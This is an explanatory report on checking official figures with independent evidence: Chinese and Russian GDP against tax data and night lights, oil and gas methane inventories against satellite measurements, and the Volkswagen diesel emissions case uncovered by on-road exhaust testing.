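Tax records offer a check that uses neither lights nor the official output figures. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* uses value-added tax data to re-estimate the output of industrial, construction, wholesale and retail firms, and finds that growth from 2010 to 2016 was 1.8 percentage points lower than reported. Although the tax office is also part of the Chinese state, firms have little reason to overstate what they owe it. The paper also concludes that local statistics became less truthful after 2008 and that the national statistics office did not correct for this enough. If so, the official figures already contained some exaggeration in the years that Clark and colleagues used to set their scale. The excess was in investment, one of the components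 in which Martinez found a steeper line for autocracies.

That makes overstatement in the 2010s more likely than understatement, but the exaggeration need not be constant. In the first quarter of 2020, when China locked down against Covid-19, the government reported that growth had fallen from about 6 per cent to −6.8 per cent, so it was not trying to hide every bad quarter. The New York Fed later found that the average of three alternative indicators fell only about two-thirds as much.

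### Russia: shrinking, slowing or standing still

Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, wrote that Russia claims its economy grew by around 13 per cent between 2020 and 2024. Sweden estimated from night lights that it shrank by around 8 per cent. Her article, *Opinion piece on Russia in The New York Times*, was published on the Swedish government's website in May 2026. Ma (2026), in *Russia's economy is much worse than it seems*, reported Sweden's estimate as an alternative measure of GDP and likened the official data to a Potemkin village.

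The Swedish government did not publish a method with the estimate. The article names no satellite, correction or elasticity and gives no margin of error, so readers cannot tell even how much the light changed. At Henderson and colleagues' elasticity of 0.28, an 8 per cent fall in GDP corresponds to a 26 per cent fall in light. If GDP moved one for one with light, it would correspond to an 8 per cent fall in light.

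The claim also goes well beyond the kind of exaggeration Martinez measured. Dividing Russia's official growth by 1.35 would still leave growth of nearly 10 per cent over the four years. Multiplying a negative growth rate by the same factor would make the contraction look worse, so to report 13 per cent growth instead of an 8 per cent contraction, Russian statisticians would have to invent output or badly understate inflation.

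Malmer Stenergard suspects the second. In 2024 Russia reported inflation of around 10 per cent while its central bank raised interest rates to 21 per cent. This gives her suspicion some support, although a central bank may also raise rates to head off inflation it expects. Recalculating GDP from official data doesn't help much. As Voronenko pointed out in *Seven mistakes in analyzing data from Russia*, the state agency Rosstat publishes both the price indices and the money totals, so the calculation is circular.

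Econbrowser's *Russian GDP in Question* (2026) reports a calculation by Vlasiuk and colleagues that replaces the official inflation rate. It puts Russian output in 2024 about 1.5 per cent below its 2021 level, instead of 7.3 per cent above it. The official figures imply that the economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine. If that growth figure is right, the economy was still about 4 per cent larger in 2024 than in 2020, which is about 12 points above the Swedish estimate.

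The Russian and Swedish governments both have an interest in the number. Moscow wants sanctions to look useless, while Malmer Stenergard argues in the article that they are working and calls for a ban on insuring, financing or otherwise serving ships that carry Russian oil, gas or coal. A Swedish government statement carried by IEU Monitoring (2025) describes an earlier study of the Russian economy as part of an effort to combat Russian propaganda. Without a method to check, outsiders have to take Sweden's estimate on trust, as they do Russia's, though Sweden's interest doesn't make its estimate wrong.

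Academic studies of the same lights have less dramatic findings. *Shedding light on the Russia-Ukraine War* (Hande, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) found that Russia's total light was almost unchanged between 2022 and 2025, while Ukraine's fell by half. *Russia's Wartime Economy* (Barbakadze, Fidrmuc and colleagues, 2026) found that the Russian economy slowed after the invasion.

These two findings conflict less than they seem to. Hande and colleagues compared the whole country's total light from one January to the next. In a project summary with the same title as the 2026 paper, Hulényi, Barbakadze and colleagues describe measuring how much each city's light had grown since the same month a year earlier and looking for a break in that growth at the time of the invasion. If Russia's light had been growing by 3 per cent a year and then stopped growing, the first method would show no change and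 the second would show a slowdown.

A national total can also hide what happens in cities. Suppose cities give off 80 units of light and gas fields 20. If the cities dim by 5 per cent and the gas fields brighten by 20 per cent, the total stays at 100.

The two studies largely agree on geography. Barbakadze and colleagues found that western and north-western regions did worst, while the south and south-east improved relative to the rest. *The economies of Russia and Ukraine in the war*, a summary of Hande and colleagues' work, reports that light fell by 10 to 59 per cent in Russian regions near Ukraine and grew by 8 to 19 per cent in eastern ones. Regional comparisons are safer than the national total because a sensor fault common to the whole country cancels out, though power cuts and troops can still distort them. The regions with fighting were surprisingly bright, which Hande and colleagues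 tentatively attribute to the armies' supply lines.

Hande and colleagues also infer that Russia's civilian economy shrank, because military spending rose while total light did not change. That follows only if military production emits about as much light per unit of value as the activity it replaced. If a shell factory adds a lot to GDP but little light, total output could have grown without any civilian decline.

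### From raw images to Russian GDP

Russia is hard to measure from orbit. The Yamal-Nenets region in the Arctic, which produces 90 per cent of Russia's gas, grew much brighter during the war despite reports that national gas production was falling. Hande and colleagues corrected for gas flares and took the brightening as a sign of strong activity. The correction matters because companies burn off gas they can't sell or pipe away, so any flare light left in the data could increase as exports fall and make a decline look like growth.

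The northern lights can also distort measurements in the Arctic. The sun became more active towards a peak in 2024, so any aurora the filters missed would tend to make later years look brighter. Hande and colleagues corrected for this too.

January nights are long and dark even in the far north, where summer nights never get dark, but snow can distort the measurements. Snow reflects street lighting upwards, so a city can look brighter after a heavy fall even if its lighting hasn't changed. Zhizhin (2024) noted in *Mapping of Dimmed Nighttime Lights in Ukraine During the War* that the Russian city of Belgorod looked brighter in 2022, potentially because of greater snow cover. Thin cloud makes the ground below look dimmer, so if an algorithm accepts partly cloudy nights, the dimming in a cloudy January can be mistaken for a recession. Hande and colleagues use their own cloud correction instead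 of the standard one, and they promised to release the code, which would let others see how each choice affects the total.

The choice of base year can reverse a conclusion. Russia's light reached a low in 2023 and then partly recovered, so the series shows growth when measured from 2023 but none when measured from 2022. Sweden's comparison started from 2020, when the pandemic had depressed output, so it mixes the recovery of 2021 with the effects of the war. The study by Barbakadze and colleagues may have a related problem. If light growth in 2021 was unusually high because it was measured against a pandemic year, some slowdown would have followed even without an invasion.

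Even a perfect series of Russian light would not give Russian GDP without further assumptions. One simple way to convert it is

predicted growth = average growth + 0.28 × (light growth − average light growth)

where the averages are for all countries. The world's light has been growing by about 2 per cent a year. If the average economy grows by 3 per cent, a country whose light doesn't change has a predicted growth rate of 3 − 0.28 × 2, or about 2.4 per cent. An analyst who assumes instead that unchanged light means unchanged output gets zero. Over three years the two disagree by about 7 per cent of GDP, with no dispute about the images. The 0.28 itself comes from the older DMSP satellites and need not hold for VIIRS.

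### How France grew dimmer without growing poorer

*Satellite imagery reveals increasing volatility in human night-time activity* (Li, Wang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analyses 1.16 million daily VIIRS images from 2014 to 2022. The world's total light rose by 16 per cent over that period, with brightening in some places adding 34 per cent and dimming in others removing 18 per cent. Light fell by 22 per cent in Britain, 21 per cent in the Netherlands and 33 per cent in France.

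Ruhr University Bochum's *Satellites capture the glowing pulse of human civilization* (2026) attributes France's dimming mainly to the many towns that now switch off their street lamps after midnight to save energy and reduce light pollution. VIIRS passes over later than that, so it records a dark street even if the lamps were on all evening. France's economy grew between 2014 and 2022, but applying an elasticity of 0.28 to its lights would give a fall in output of about a tenth.

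Venezuela's light fell by 26 per cent over the same period, in what Li and colleagues describe as a systemic collapse. France's fell by more, so an observer who saw only the national totals would think France was in deeper trouble.

New lamps can have the same effect as switching off old ones. VIIRS responds mainly to wavelengths between 500 and 900 nanometres, and white LEDs emit some of their light in the blue, below that range. When a town replaces its orange sodium lamps with LEDs, the satellite can record less light even if the street looks just as bright to a pedestrian. Li and colleagues warn that simple correlations between light and GDP may therefore mislead. One of them, Christopher Kyba, has a reason to stress the limits of present satellites because he leads a proposal for a new European night-light satellite, but anyone in a French town can check whether the lamps go off.

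Spotmedia's *How well Moscow is doing is visible at night. From satellite* reports that Sweden's finance minister, Elisabeth Svantesson, told an audience at Davos that Moscow was dimmer in an image from 2023 than in one from 2021, and took this as a sign of falling living standards. New lamps, an energy-saving rule or a winter with less snow could also explain the difference.

The French problem mostly doesn't affect Martinez's results, because his data end in 2013 and the DMSP satellites pass over in the evening, before the lamps go off. Anyone who repeats his test with VIIRS will have to account for it. If light in the freest countries depends more on lighting policy and less on output, the line relating their GDP to light will flatten. The line for autocracies would then look steeper by comparison, even if no autocracy had altered its figures.

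## Methane satellites and reported emissions

Satellites can check methane figures more directly than GDP figures. Light at night is only a proxy for a country's output, but methane absorbs sunlight, so satellites can detect the gas that companies and governments report. Methane escapes from oil wells, pipelines, coal mines, landfills and cattle, and over 20 years it traps about 80 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Oil companies could sell much of the methane they lose, but reporting a low figure is easier than using crews and equipment to find leaks.

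### How an inventory misses leaks

Most reported methane figures come from an emissions inventory rather than from measurements of the gas. To compile one, an agency or a company counts equipment or output and multiplies each count by an emission factor, the assumed emission rate per unit. With N for the counts and F for the factors, total emissions are

E = N₁F₁ + N₂F₂ + N₃F₃ + …

Suppose an oil field has 200 storage tanks and the emission factor is 0.5 kilograms of methane an hour per tank. The inventory gives 100 kilograms an hour. Then a hatch sticks open on one tank, which starts to release 300 kilograms an hour. The field now emits about 400 kilograms an hour. The inventory still gives 100 because the number of tanks hasn't changed.

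The factor is an average over a sample of measured tanks, so it reflects only the faults in that sample. Because large faults are rare, a factor from a small sample is usually too low and occasionally far too high. If the researchers had measured 20 of these 200 tanks, they would have had a 90 per cent chance of missing the one with the open hatch. If they had included it, their average would have been about 15.5 kilograms an hour per tank, and the inventory would have come to 3,100 kilograms an hour, nearly eight times the actual emissions.

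Flares have a similar problem. Oil producers use them to burn gas they can't sell, which turns most of the methane into carbon dioxide. *Satellite-derived methane emissions reveal persistent gaps in global oil and gas mitigation*, by Omara, Williams and colleagues, assumes in one calculation that an efficient flare burns 98 per cent of the gas. If the flame goes out, all of the gas escapes instead of 2 per cent, and methane emissions rise fiftyfold with no change in the number of flares.

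### From absorbed sunlight to tonnes per hour

Sunlight passes through the air, reflects off the ground and travels back to the satellite. Methane absorbs certain infrared wavelengths, so the more methane there is along the path, the fainter those wavelengths are when they reach the satellite. The instrument splits the light into a spectrum, and software calculates how much methane the whole column of air contains. The method needs daylight and a clear sky, and it is harder to use over the sea, which reflects little light.

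The result is a concentration, normally about 1,900 parts per billion (ppb). Analysts subtract the background, which they estimate from cleaner air nearby, to find the excess. In a pixel 30 metres across, an excess of 100 ppb amounts to about half a kilogram of methane, so a plume covering a thousand such pixels contains about 500 kilograms.

That is a mass, and an inventory gives a rate. Analysts convert one into the other with the formula

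Q = U × IME / L

where Q is the emission rate, U is the effective wind speed and L is the length of the plume. IME stands for integrated mass enhancement, the total excess methane in the plume. For 500 kilograms of excess gas, a plume 1,000 metres long and a wind of 2 metres per second,

Q = 2 × 500 / 1,000 = 1 kilogram per second

or 3.6 tonnes an hour. The wind takes 500 seconds to carry gas the length of the plume, so the leak has to supply 500 kilograms in that time to keep the plume as it is. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls an oil or gas facility a super-emitter if it releases at least 100 kilograms an hour, and this one releases 36 times that.

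A percentage error in the wind speed produces the same percentage error in the estimate. If the true wind is 2 metres per second and the analyst uses 3, her estimate rises by half, to 5.4 tonnes an hour. She seldom has a wind gauge at the site, so she takes the wind speed from a weather model and adjusts it for the height of the plume. If the wind speed is uncertain by 30 per cent, the rest of the formula by 20 per cent, and the two errors are unrelated, the estimate is uncertain by √(30² + 20²), or 36 per cent. Measuring the gas perfectly would only reduce that to 30 per cent. Strong winds also make a leak harder to detect because they thin the plume. At 8 metres per second, the same leak would leave only 125 kilograms of gas over the same distance.

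The wind error is large, but it shouldn't favour either side, because the weather service has no stake in an oil company's figures. Two teams that use the same weather model share its errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Whole basins and single sites

The plume formula works for one plume at a time. In an oil basin, gas from thousands of small leaks mixes, so analysts divide the map into cells and estimate all the emission rates together. This method, called an inversion, uses the equation

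y = Js + background + error

where y is the list of measured columns and s is the list of unknown emission rates. The numbers in J come from a weather model and give the amount by which a tonne an hour from each cell would raise each column. A computer then searches for the emission rates that best reproduce the measurements.

| Instrument | Who runs it | Detail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | European Space Agency | Emission estimates in cells about 25 km wide | The whole world daily, but misses most individual leaks |
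| MethaneSAT | Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group | Emission estimates in cells 4 km wide | Areas 220–440 km wide, from March 2024 to June 2025 |
| GHGSat | A company of the same name | Pixels 25–30 m wide | Chosen sites, with 14 satellites |
| Tanager-1 | Carbon Mapper, a non-profit group, with the company Planet Labs | Pixels 25–30 m wide | Chosen areas; 90 per cent chance of detecting a leak above about 100 kg an hour |

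GHGSat and Tanager-1 can trace a plume to a particular facility, but they miss small leaks, so measuring a basin's total emissions requires a wide-area instrument. The International Energy Agency's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* describes a network of fixed sensors at 940 American oil and gas sites, where 80 to 90 per cent of the methane escaped at rates below 100 kilograms an hour. The share from small leaks varies by place, and an aerial survey of New Mexico's oilfields attributed about half of all emissions to super-emitters.

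Inversions with TROPOMI data usually start from an inventory and adjust it to fit the measurements, so the results are partly calibrated to the reports and less independent of them. If the inventory gives 100 tonnes an hour and the satellite data alone would give 400, an inversion that puts 80 per cent of the weight on the data produces 340, and the gap from the inventory shrinks from 300 to 240. Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, avoided this calibration by using MethaneSAT, whose finer measurements let them locate emissions without an inventory.

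Williams and colleagues still needed inventories to work out who emitted the gas, because measuring the methane in a column of air doesn't show whether it came from a well or a cow. They divided each cell's total between industries in the proportions given by several inventories, supplemented with plumes that Carbon Mapper had detected. If those inventories underestimate leaks from wells, this method attributes too much methane to cattle. A referee of their paper raised the dependence on inventories as a major concern.

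The San Joaquin basin in California shows how much the division of emissions between sources matters. The paper put total emissions at 127 tonnes an hour, of which 30 came from oil and gas. Williams, MacKay and colleagues, in *MethaneSAT data analysis of oil and gas methane emissions*, later put the total at 142 and the oil and gas part at 18. The error ranges overlap, but the estimated total rose while the oil and gas part fell by 40 per cent. The division matters much less in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, the largest oilfield in the United States, where oil and gas account for about 90 per cent of the methane.

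### What the satellites found

A 2023 study compared the methane emissions that countries report to the United Nations with 22 months of data from the satellite instrument TROPOMI. According to Bloomberg's *Methane from Oil and Gas Are Worse Than Reported to UN*, the study covered 96 per cent of global oil and gas emissions and found them 30 per cent higher than reported. The United States, Russia, Venezuela and Turkmenistan accounted for most of the difference.

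MethaneSAT published its own assessment in February 2026, based on 221 images of 45 regions that produce half the world's onshore oil and gas. Overall, oil and gas emissions were 50 per cent higher than in two widely used inventories, the EPA's and a global one called EDGAR. Emissions were three times as high as in the inventories in basins where gas supplied at least a fifth of the energy produced, but 30 per cent lower in basins that produced almost entirely oil.

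The largest gap between MethaneSAT's and the EPA's figures was in the Permian Basin, at 410 tonnes of methane an hour against 104, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field*. In Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*, Robert Jackson of Stanford University, who was not involved in the assessment, said it agreed with more than a decade of earlier research. He also pointed out that it gave a single figure for each basin's emissions intensity, without a range of uncertainty.

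In May, Williams and colleagues used 33 satellite images to estimate ranges for methane emissions in six regions. They estimated the Permian's oil and gas emissions at 408 tonnes an hour, with a 95 per cent interval from 303 to 516, so even the bottom of the range is nearly three times the EPA's figure. In part of Turkmenistan, they estimated total methane emissions at 188 tonnes an hour, compared with 22 in EDGAR and 33 in CAMS, another global inventory. But in the Iranian districts they studied, the satellite estimates were mostly similar to EDGAR's or lower.

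These comparisons are in tonnes, but companies usually set targets for the share of their gas that escapes. Dozens have promised to cut that share to 0.2 per cent by 2030, a goal that none of MethaneSAT's 45 regions met. The share can be misleading for places that mainly produce oil and sell little gas. Of the six regions, the one in Iran and Iraq had the highest loss rate, at 18.6 per cent of the gas it sold, compared with 2.6 per cent in the Permian. But relative to all the energy it produced, its emissions were as low as the Permian's.

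Aircraft measurements support the American results. EDF flew a version of MethaneSAT's instrument over 12 American basins and estimated their emissions at 7.5 million tonnes a year, more than four times the EPA's figure. Because EDF used the same technology for both sets of measurements, a flaw in the method could affect both. Williams and colleagues' estimate for the Permian was also close to recent estimates from TROPOMI data, which is better evidence because a different agency built that instrument.

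The gap extends beyond oilfields to cities. ABC News' *Methane emissions from US urban areas 'widely' underestimated, satellite observations suggest* (2026) describes a study that used TROPOMI to measure methane over 12 American cities and found emissions up to 80 per cent above the EPA's figures. Xiaolin Wang of Harvard, the study's lead author, said a key reason was landfills, where the pipes that collect gas often capture less than expected.

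### Blind tests with known amounts of gas

Researchers check satellites with controlled release tests, releasing methane at a metered rate as a satellite passes overhead. In a single-blind test, the people analysing the image don't know whether gas was flowing or how much. Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues conducted what they believed was the first such test of satellites, with five independent teams (*Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions*, 2023).

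Adam Brandt, Frances Reuland and others at Stanford published a far larger test in *Nature* in October 2026. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) reports that the researchers timed 481 methane releases in the Arizona desert to coincide with passes by 11 satellites, and that 15 teams in nine countries analysed the images. With few clouds and moderate wind, the satellites reliably detected plumes at rates of about 50 to 200 kilograms an hour.

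Detection rates varied widely with the type of instrument. According to the idw press release *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026), sensors designed for methane detected 92 to 100 per cent of the plumes in clear weather. Sensors adapted from other uses detected 62 to 88 per cent, and general land-imaging satellites 29 to 37 per cent. Most estimates of the emission rate were within 50 per cent of the true value, and on average the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. Automated AI detection did worse and raised many false alarms.

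In the two-measurement model, u is therefore large for any one plume but averages close to zero. A leak of 150 kilograms an hour could be measured as 75, below the EPA's threshold for a super-emitter. But if 100 leaks of similar size each have an independent error of 50 per cent, the error in their total is only about 5 per cent. The satellites are therefore better at checking the sum of many reports than at proving one company's figure wrong.

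The test conditions were favourable. Desert ground is bright, desert skies are often clear, and the analysts knew where to look for a plume. Results can be much worse elsewhere. The IEA describes another controlled release study, at five sites, in which measurements from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground instruments differed by up to a factor of ten.

Nobody can test a basin-wide methane estimate with a controlled release, because that would mean releasing hundreds of tonnes an hour from thousands of places. Confidence in MethaneSAT's totals therefore depends on the physics of the measurement and on agreement with other instruments.

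### Few overpasses, old inventories and an interested owner

MethaneSAT imaged each of the six regions only a few times, and each image reflects no more than the previous 28 hours of emissions. The referee questioned whether such a sample could represent a year's emissions. Williams and colleagues removed the images one at a time and found that the regional totals changed little. They also checked for seasonal bias using monthly TROPOMI estimates, and the results suggested that their figure for the San Joaquin basin might be about 10 per cent too low. Neither check measures night-time emissions. If crews vent gas mainly during working hours, daytime images will overstate the daily average.

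Intermittent leaks distort emissions estimates more for single sites than for basins. The IEA cites a study in which coal sites were emitting 47 per cent of the time and oil and gas sites about 15 per cent. A satellite that passes once over a site emitting 15 per cent of the time has an 85 per cent chance of missing its emissions, and ten passes at unrelated times still leave a 20 per cent chance of missing them every time. An analyst can just as easily overestimate emissions by assuming that an observed leak never stops. A leak of one tonne an hour would release 8,760 tonnes a year if it were continuous, but about 1,300 if the site emitted 15 per cent of the time.

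A single image can give a fair total for a basin even though it misses most of the sites that will leak that week, because intermittent emissions average out across many sites. If 1,000 sites each emit 15 per cent of the time, independently of one another, an image will show about 150 of them emitting, give or take 11.

The EPA raised a different objection, telling Gizmodo that the satellite's observations did not overlap in time with any of its published data. MethaneSAT collected its data in 2024 and 2025, while the EPA map that Williams and colleagues used describes 2020. Omara and colleagues dealt with a similar mismatch by scaling a 2020 inventory in line with each region's oil and gas production, which raised the total by roughly 25 per cent. This correction is too small to explain the gap between the EPA and satellite figures for the Permian. Even if production there had doubled since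 2020, scaling would raise the EPA's 104 tonnes to 208, about half of what the satellite measured.

EDF, which owns MethaneSAT, also has an interest in the result, because it campaigns for stricter methane rules and large gaps between reported and measured emissions help its case. Although the oil companies had no control over the satellite, EDF built it, chose where to point it and employs many of the researchers who analysed the data.

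Several facts reduce this worry. EDF has put the data online for others to reanalyse, and anonymous referees reviewed the paper on the six regions. EDF also published the finding that mainly oil-producing basins emit 30 per cent less than the inventories' figures, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only to embarrass the industry. Data from TROPOMI, which belongs to a public agency, also show under-reporting. When Inside Climate News asked the American Petroleum Institute about the assessment, its spokesperson talked about the industry's efforts to cut emissions and did not dispute the numbers.

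### Wrong factors or false reports

The EPA's inventory is the agency's own estimate, so a gap between it and satellite measurements doesn't show that any company lied. Some of the underlying data do come from companies, and Robert Howarth of Cornell University told ABC News that the EPA often relies on data reported by industry, with no independent verification. Still, most of the evidence suggests that the inventory's emission factors are wrong.

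Emission factors that don't account for faulty equipment are a more likely cause of low inventory estimates than deliberate under-reporting. Under-reporting should make inventories too low everywhere, but they are too high in mainly oil-producing basins. The EDGAR and CAMS estimates for Turkmenistan are also far below the satellite's total, and the European researchers who compile them have no reason to understate the Turkmen gas industry's emissions. They could be relying on false production figures from the Turkmen government, but the government would have to hide more than four-fifths of its production to explain the gap.

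Old wells probably explain part of the American gap. In eight American basins, MethaneSAT found that 40 per cent of emissions from areas that only produce oil and gas came from places that accounted for less than 7 per cent of production. Low-producing wells tend to be old and leaky, so an inventory that ties emissions to production will underestimate their emissions.

New Mexico and Texas offer a rough test of whether the gap between measured and official emissions is wider where operators have a motive to misreport, as it was with the ski resorts. New Mexico requires operators to capture 98 per cent of their gas by the end of 2026, which gives them a reason to hide leaks, and Texas has no such rule. If operators were falsifying their data to avoid penalties, the gap should be wider in New Mexico. Instead, Williams and colleagues found emissions about twice the EPA's estimate in two New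 Mexico counties and about ten times the estimate in Reeves County, Texas. New Mexico's wells probably do leak less, and national emission factors don't reflect the difference.

This doesn't clear the companies, because they can benefit from a low factor without falsifying their reports. EDF notes that the EPA updated its reporting requirements partly to provide the basis for a federal charge on wasted methane. Congress designed the charge to apply only to large facilities' methane emissions above a set threshold, so a low factor could save money for a company whose emissions exceed it. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes the oil and gas industry as trying to weaken methane reporting while saving the federal emissions system it relies on. A company that lobbies to keep a factor it knows is too low isn't making an honest mistake, even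 if it doesn't falsify its report.

Finding out which companies under-report requires both reported and measured figures for each one. In March 2026 Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's environment committee, announced an inquiry into the Permian discrepancy. He asked eight companies, including ExxonMobil and Chevron, to send their current methane estimates by 1 April and explain how they measured them. As a member of the minority party, he could not compel the companies to hand over the figures.

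Even full answers would provide only the reported emissions, which would still have to be compared with measurements. In the Permian, different companies' wells are too close together for MethaneSAT's maps to separate their emissions. Instruments such as Tanager-1 can link a large plume to the company that owns the source, but they miss small leaks that should count toward that company's total.

### Hiding emissions from a satellite

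A company can also reduce what a satellite detects without changing what it emits. The night-light sensor VIIRS can identify gas flares by their heat and light. An enclosed flare burns the gas inside a chamber, which hides the flame from above, so estimates of flaring based on satellite images will be too low. Operators have honest reasons to enclose a flare, since this reduces glare and noise and shelters the flame from the wind. A methane satellite can still detect unburned methane if enough escapes, because the gas absorbs sunlight once it leaves the chimney.

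An operator could avoid detection by venting gas at night, under cloud or between satellite overpasses, which are predictable. It could also spread a release over several small vents, each below the detection limit of instruments that image single sites. An outsider would struggle to prove intent, because ordinary maintenance can follow the same pattern.

The best defence is to combine instruments that miss different emissions. Wide-area maps include gas from small vents, and sensors on the ground work at night. More satellites also shorten the gaps between overpasses. Carbon Mapper's second satellite, Tanager-2, went into orbit on 1 October 2026 (Pollution Online, *Tanager 2 Launch To Scale Up Carbon Mapper's Methane Impact*, 2026). Within two weeks, Tanager-2 had confirmed a Texas plume that Tanager-1 had detected two days earlier.

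### Detection without a duty to respond

Many operators have little need to hide their leaks, because nothing happens when a satellite finds them. Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026), in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*, report that Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices to companies in 13 American states during the year and that about half responded. The United Nations alert system, which draws on 35 satellites and notifies governments, had a response rate of 12 per cent in 2025.

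Biden-era US rules give independent measurements legal force by requiring operators to investigate when certified outside groups report a super-emitter to the EPA. In October 2026 President Trump announced that he was ending the Biden methane rules, and the EPA proposed weaker standards for oil and gas operators. Newsroom America's *Newsom Touts Second Methane-Detecting Satellite* (2026), which draws on a statement from California's governor, reports that the plan would remove the duty to respond to outside reports. The American Petroleum Institute praised the rollback and said it wanted more workable rules.

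California runs its own programme, in which the state regulator follows up satellite detections. The governor's office credits it with helping to stop 50 large leaks, 30 of them at landfills. The governor, a political opponent of the president, wants the programme to look successful, but operators evidently respond more often when a regulator can penalise them.

The EU adopted a methane regulation in 2024 that also covers imported fuel. Importers were due to show from January 2027 that their suppliers monitor, report and verify emissions to a standard equivalent to the EU's. The European Commission proposed a one-year delay as energy prices rose during the conflict in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes one-year delay to methane import rules* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Methane regulation* (2026) reports that member states backed the same delay. The European Parliament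 voted for a three-year delay.

Negotiators agreed to delay the EU's methane rules for fossil fuel importers by two years. The rules will now apply to importers from 1 January 2029, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026). From 5 August 2030, importers and EU producers will have to report how much methane they emit per unit of energy. Parliament approved the deal on 26 November 2026 by 341 votes to 224, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026), though it still needed formal endorsement to take effect.

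## The Volkswagen case and on-road testing of exhaust

A new car needs a certified emissions figure before it can go on sale. Reported methane figures are often wrong because nobody measured the gas, but the certified figure comes from measuring a real car with good instruments. Its weakness is that the carmaker knows in advance exactly how the test will run. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted selling diesel cars whose software recognised the official test and ran the full emission controls only while it lasted. The investigation began with researchers from West Virginia University, who had driven three cars around California with a gas analyser on board.

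### Why a car can recognise its exhaust test

In the official test, a car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn under its wheels. A driver follows a fixed speed profile while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American profile, FTP-75, imitates a city journey of 17.8 kilometres with 23 stops and lasts about 31 minutes. Regulators publish the profile so any laboratory can repeat the test and compare cars fairly. Publishing it also lets a carmaker store the profile in the engine computer, which can check whether the car is following it.

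The computer can also use other clues that a car is being tested. *How They Did It*, a 2017 analysis of engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, gives an example from the early 1990s, when regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines burned a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit, and the company paid an $11 million fine.

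American law calls such a mechanism a defeat device. The term covers anything that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with a few exceptions, such as for protecting the engine from damage.

Diesel engines give carmakers a strong reason to cheat on emissions tests. They produce both soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help to form smog, and most ways of reducing one make the other worse or have drawbacks for the owner. Feeding exhaust back into the engine lowers NOx but makes more soot, which clogs the filter. A NOx trap fills up within five minutes and then needs a burst of extra fuel to clean it. The alternative is to inject urea into the exhaust, but the owner has to keep refilling the urea tank. If the controls run at full strength only during the test, the car passes and the owner avoids most of these drawbacks.

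### How a PEMS measures exhaust on the road

A portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) is a gas analyser that travels in the car. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, describe the one they used in California. A probe at the tailpipe draws exhaust through a line heated to 191 degrees Celsius, which keeps vapour from condensing. The analyser measures the NOx concentration from the light given off in a chemical reaction. A meter records how much exhaust is flowing, and a GPS receiver records the distance. The result is

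grams per kilometre = (concentration × exhaust flow × gas density, added up over the trip) / distance

Suppose a car's exhaust contains 100 parts per million (ppm) of NOx and flows at one cubic metre a minute. A cubic metre of NOx weighs about 1.9 kilograms, so the car emits 0.19 grams a minute. At 60 kilometres an hour, that is 0.19 grams per kilometre. The American limit for the cars in the study was 0.044 grams per kilometre, which corresponds to 23 ppm in this example.

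The analyser's specified accuracy was 2.5 per cent of its 1,600 ppm range, or 40 ppm. An error that large could make a clean car look dirty, so the instrument was poorly suited to detecting a car slightly over the limit. It could still detect one at 15 times the limit, which here would mean about 345 ppm. Thompson and colleagues also checked the PEMS against laboratory instruments by running both on one of the cars.

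With two people and the test instruments on board, the two Volkswagens weighed 9 and 11 per cent more than the weight set for their official test. A separate petrol generator powered the instruments, so they did not draw on the cars' engines.

### Three diesels in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit group that supplies research to environmental regulators, commissioned the study because researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars on the road exceeded European NOx limits by an average factor of four to seven. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, recall that the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low NOx was feasible. American limits were stricter, so European diesels built for the American market looked like a good way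 to show this.

The study therefore needed the cars to be clean. The university had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received $69,000. Arvind Thiruvengadam, one of the researchers, says in MPR News' *How a little lab in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's big cheat* that the team hoped to write some journal papers and would have been happy with three readers. John German of the ICCT says of the fraud, "We had no idea that this was out there."

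The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap, and a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 that both used urea. They rented the Jetta and the BMW and got the Passat from a private owner, so neither manufacturer could prepare its cars. None of the cars showed a fault code. The team had planned to test around West Virginia and northern Florida, but went to southern California to find suitable cars. There they could use the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, to see how the Volkswagens performed in the official test.

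The team drove five routes. One was a motorway run between Ontario and Los Angeles, three were in the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and one climbed about 1,000 metres towards Mount Baldy and came back down.

| Car | NOx in the official test (limit 0.044 g/km) | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 |
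| BMW X5 | Not tested in the laboratory | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain route |

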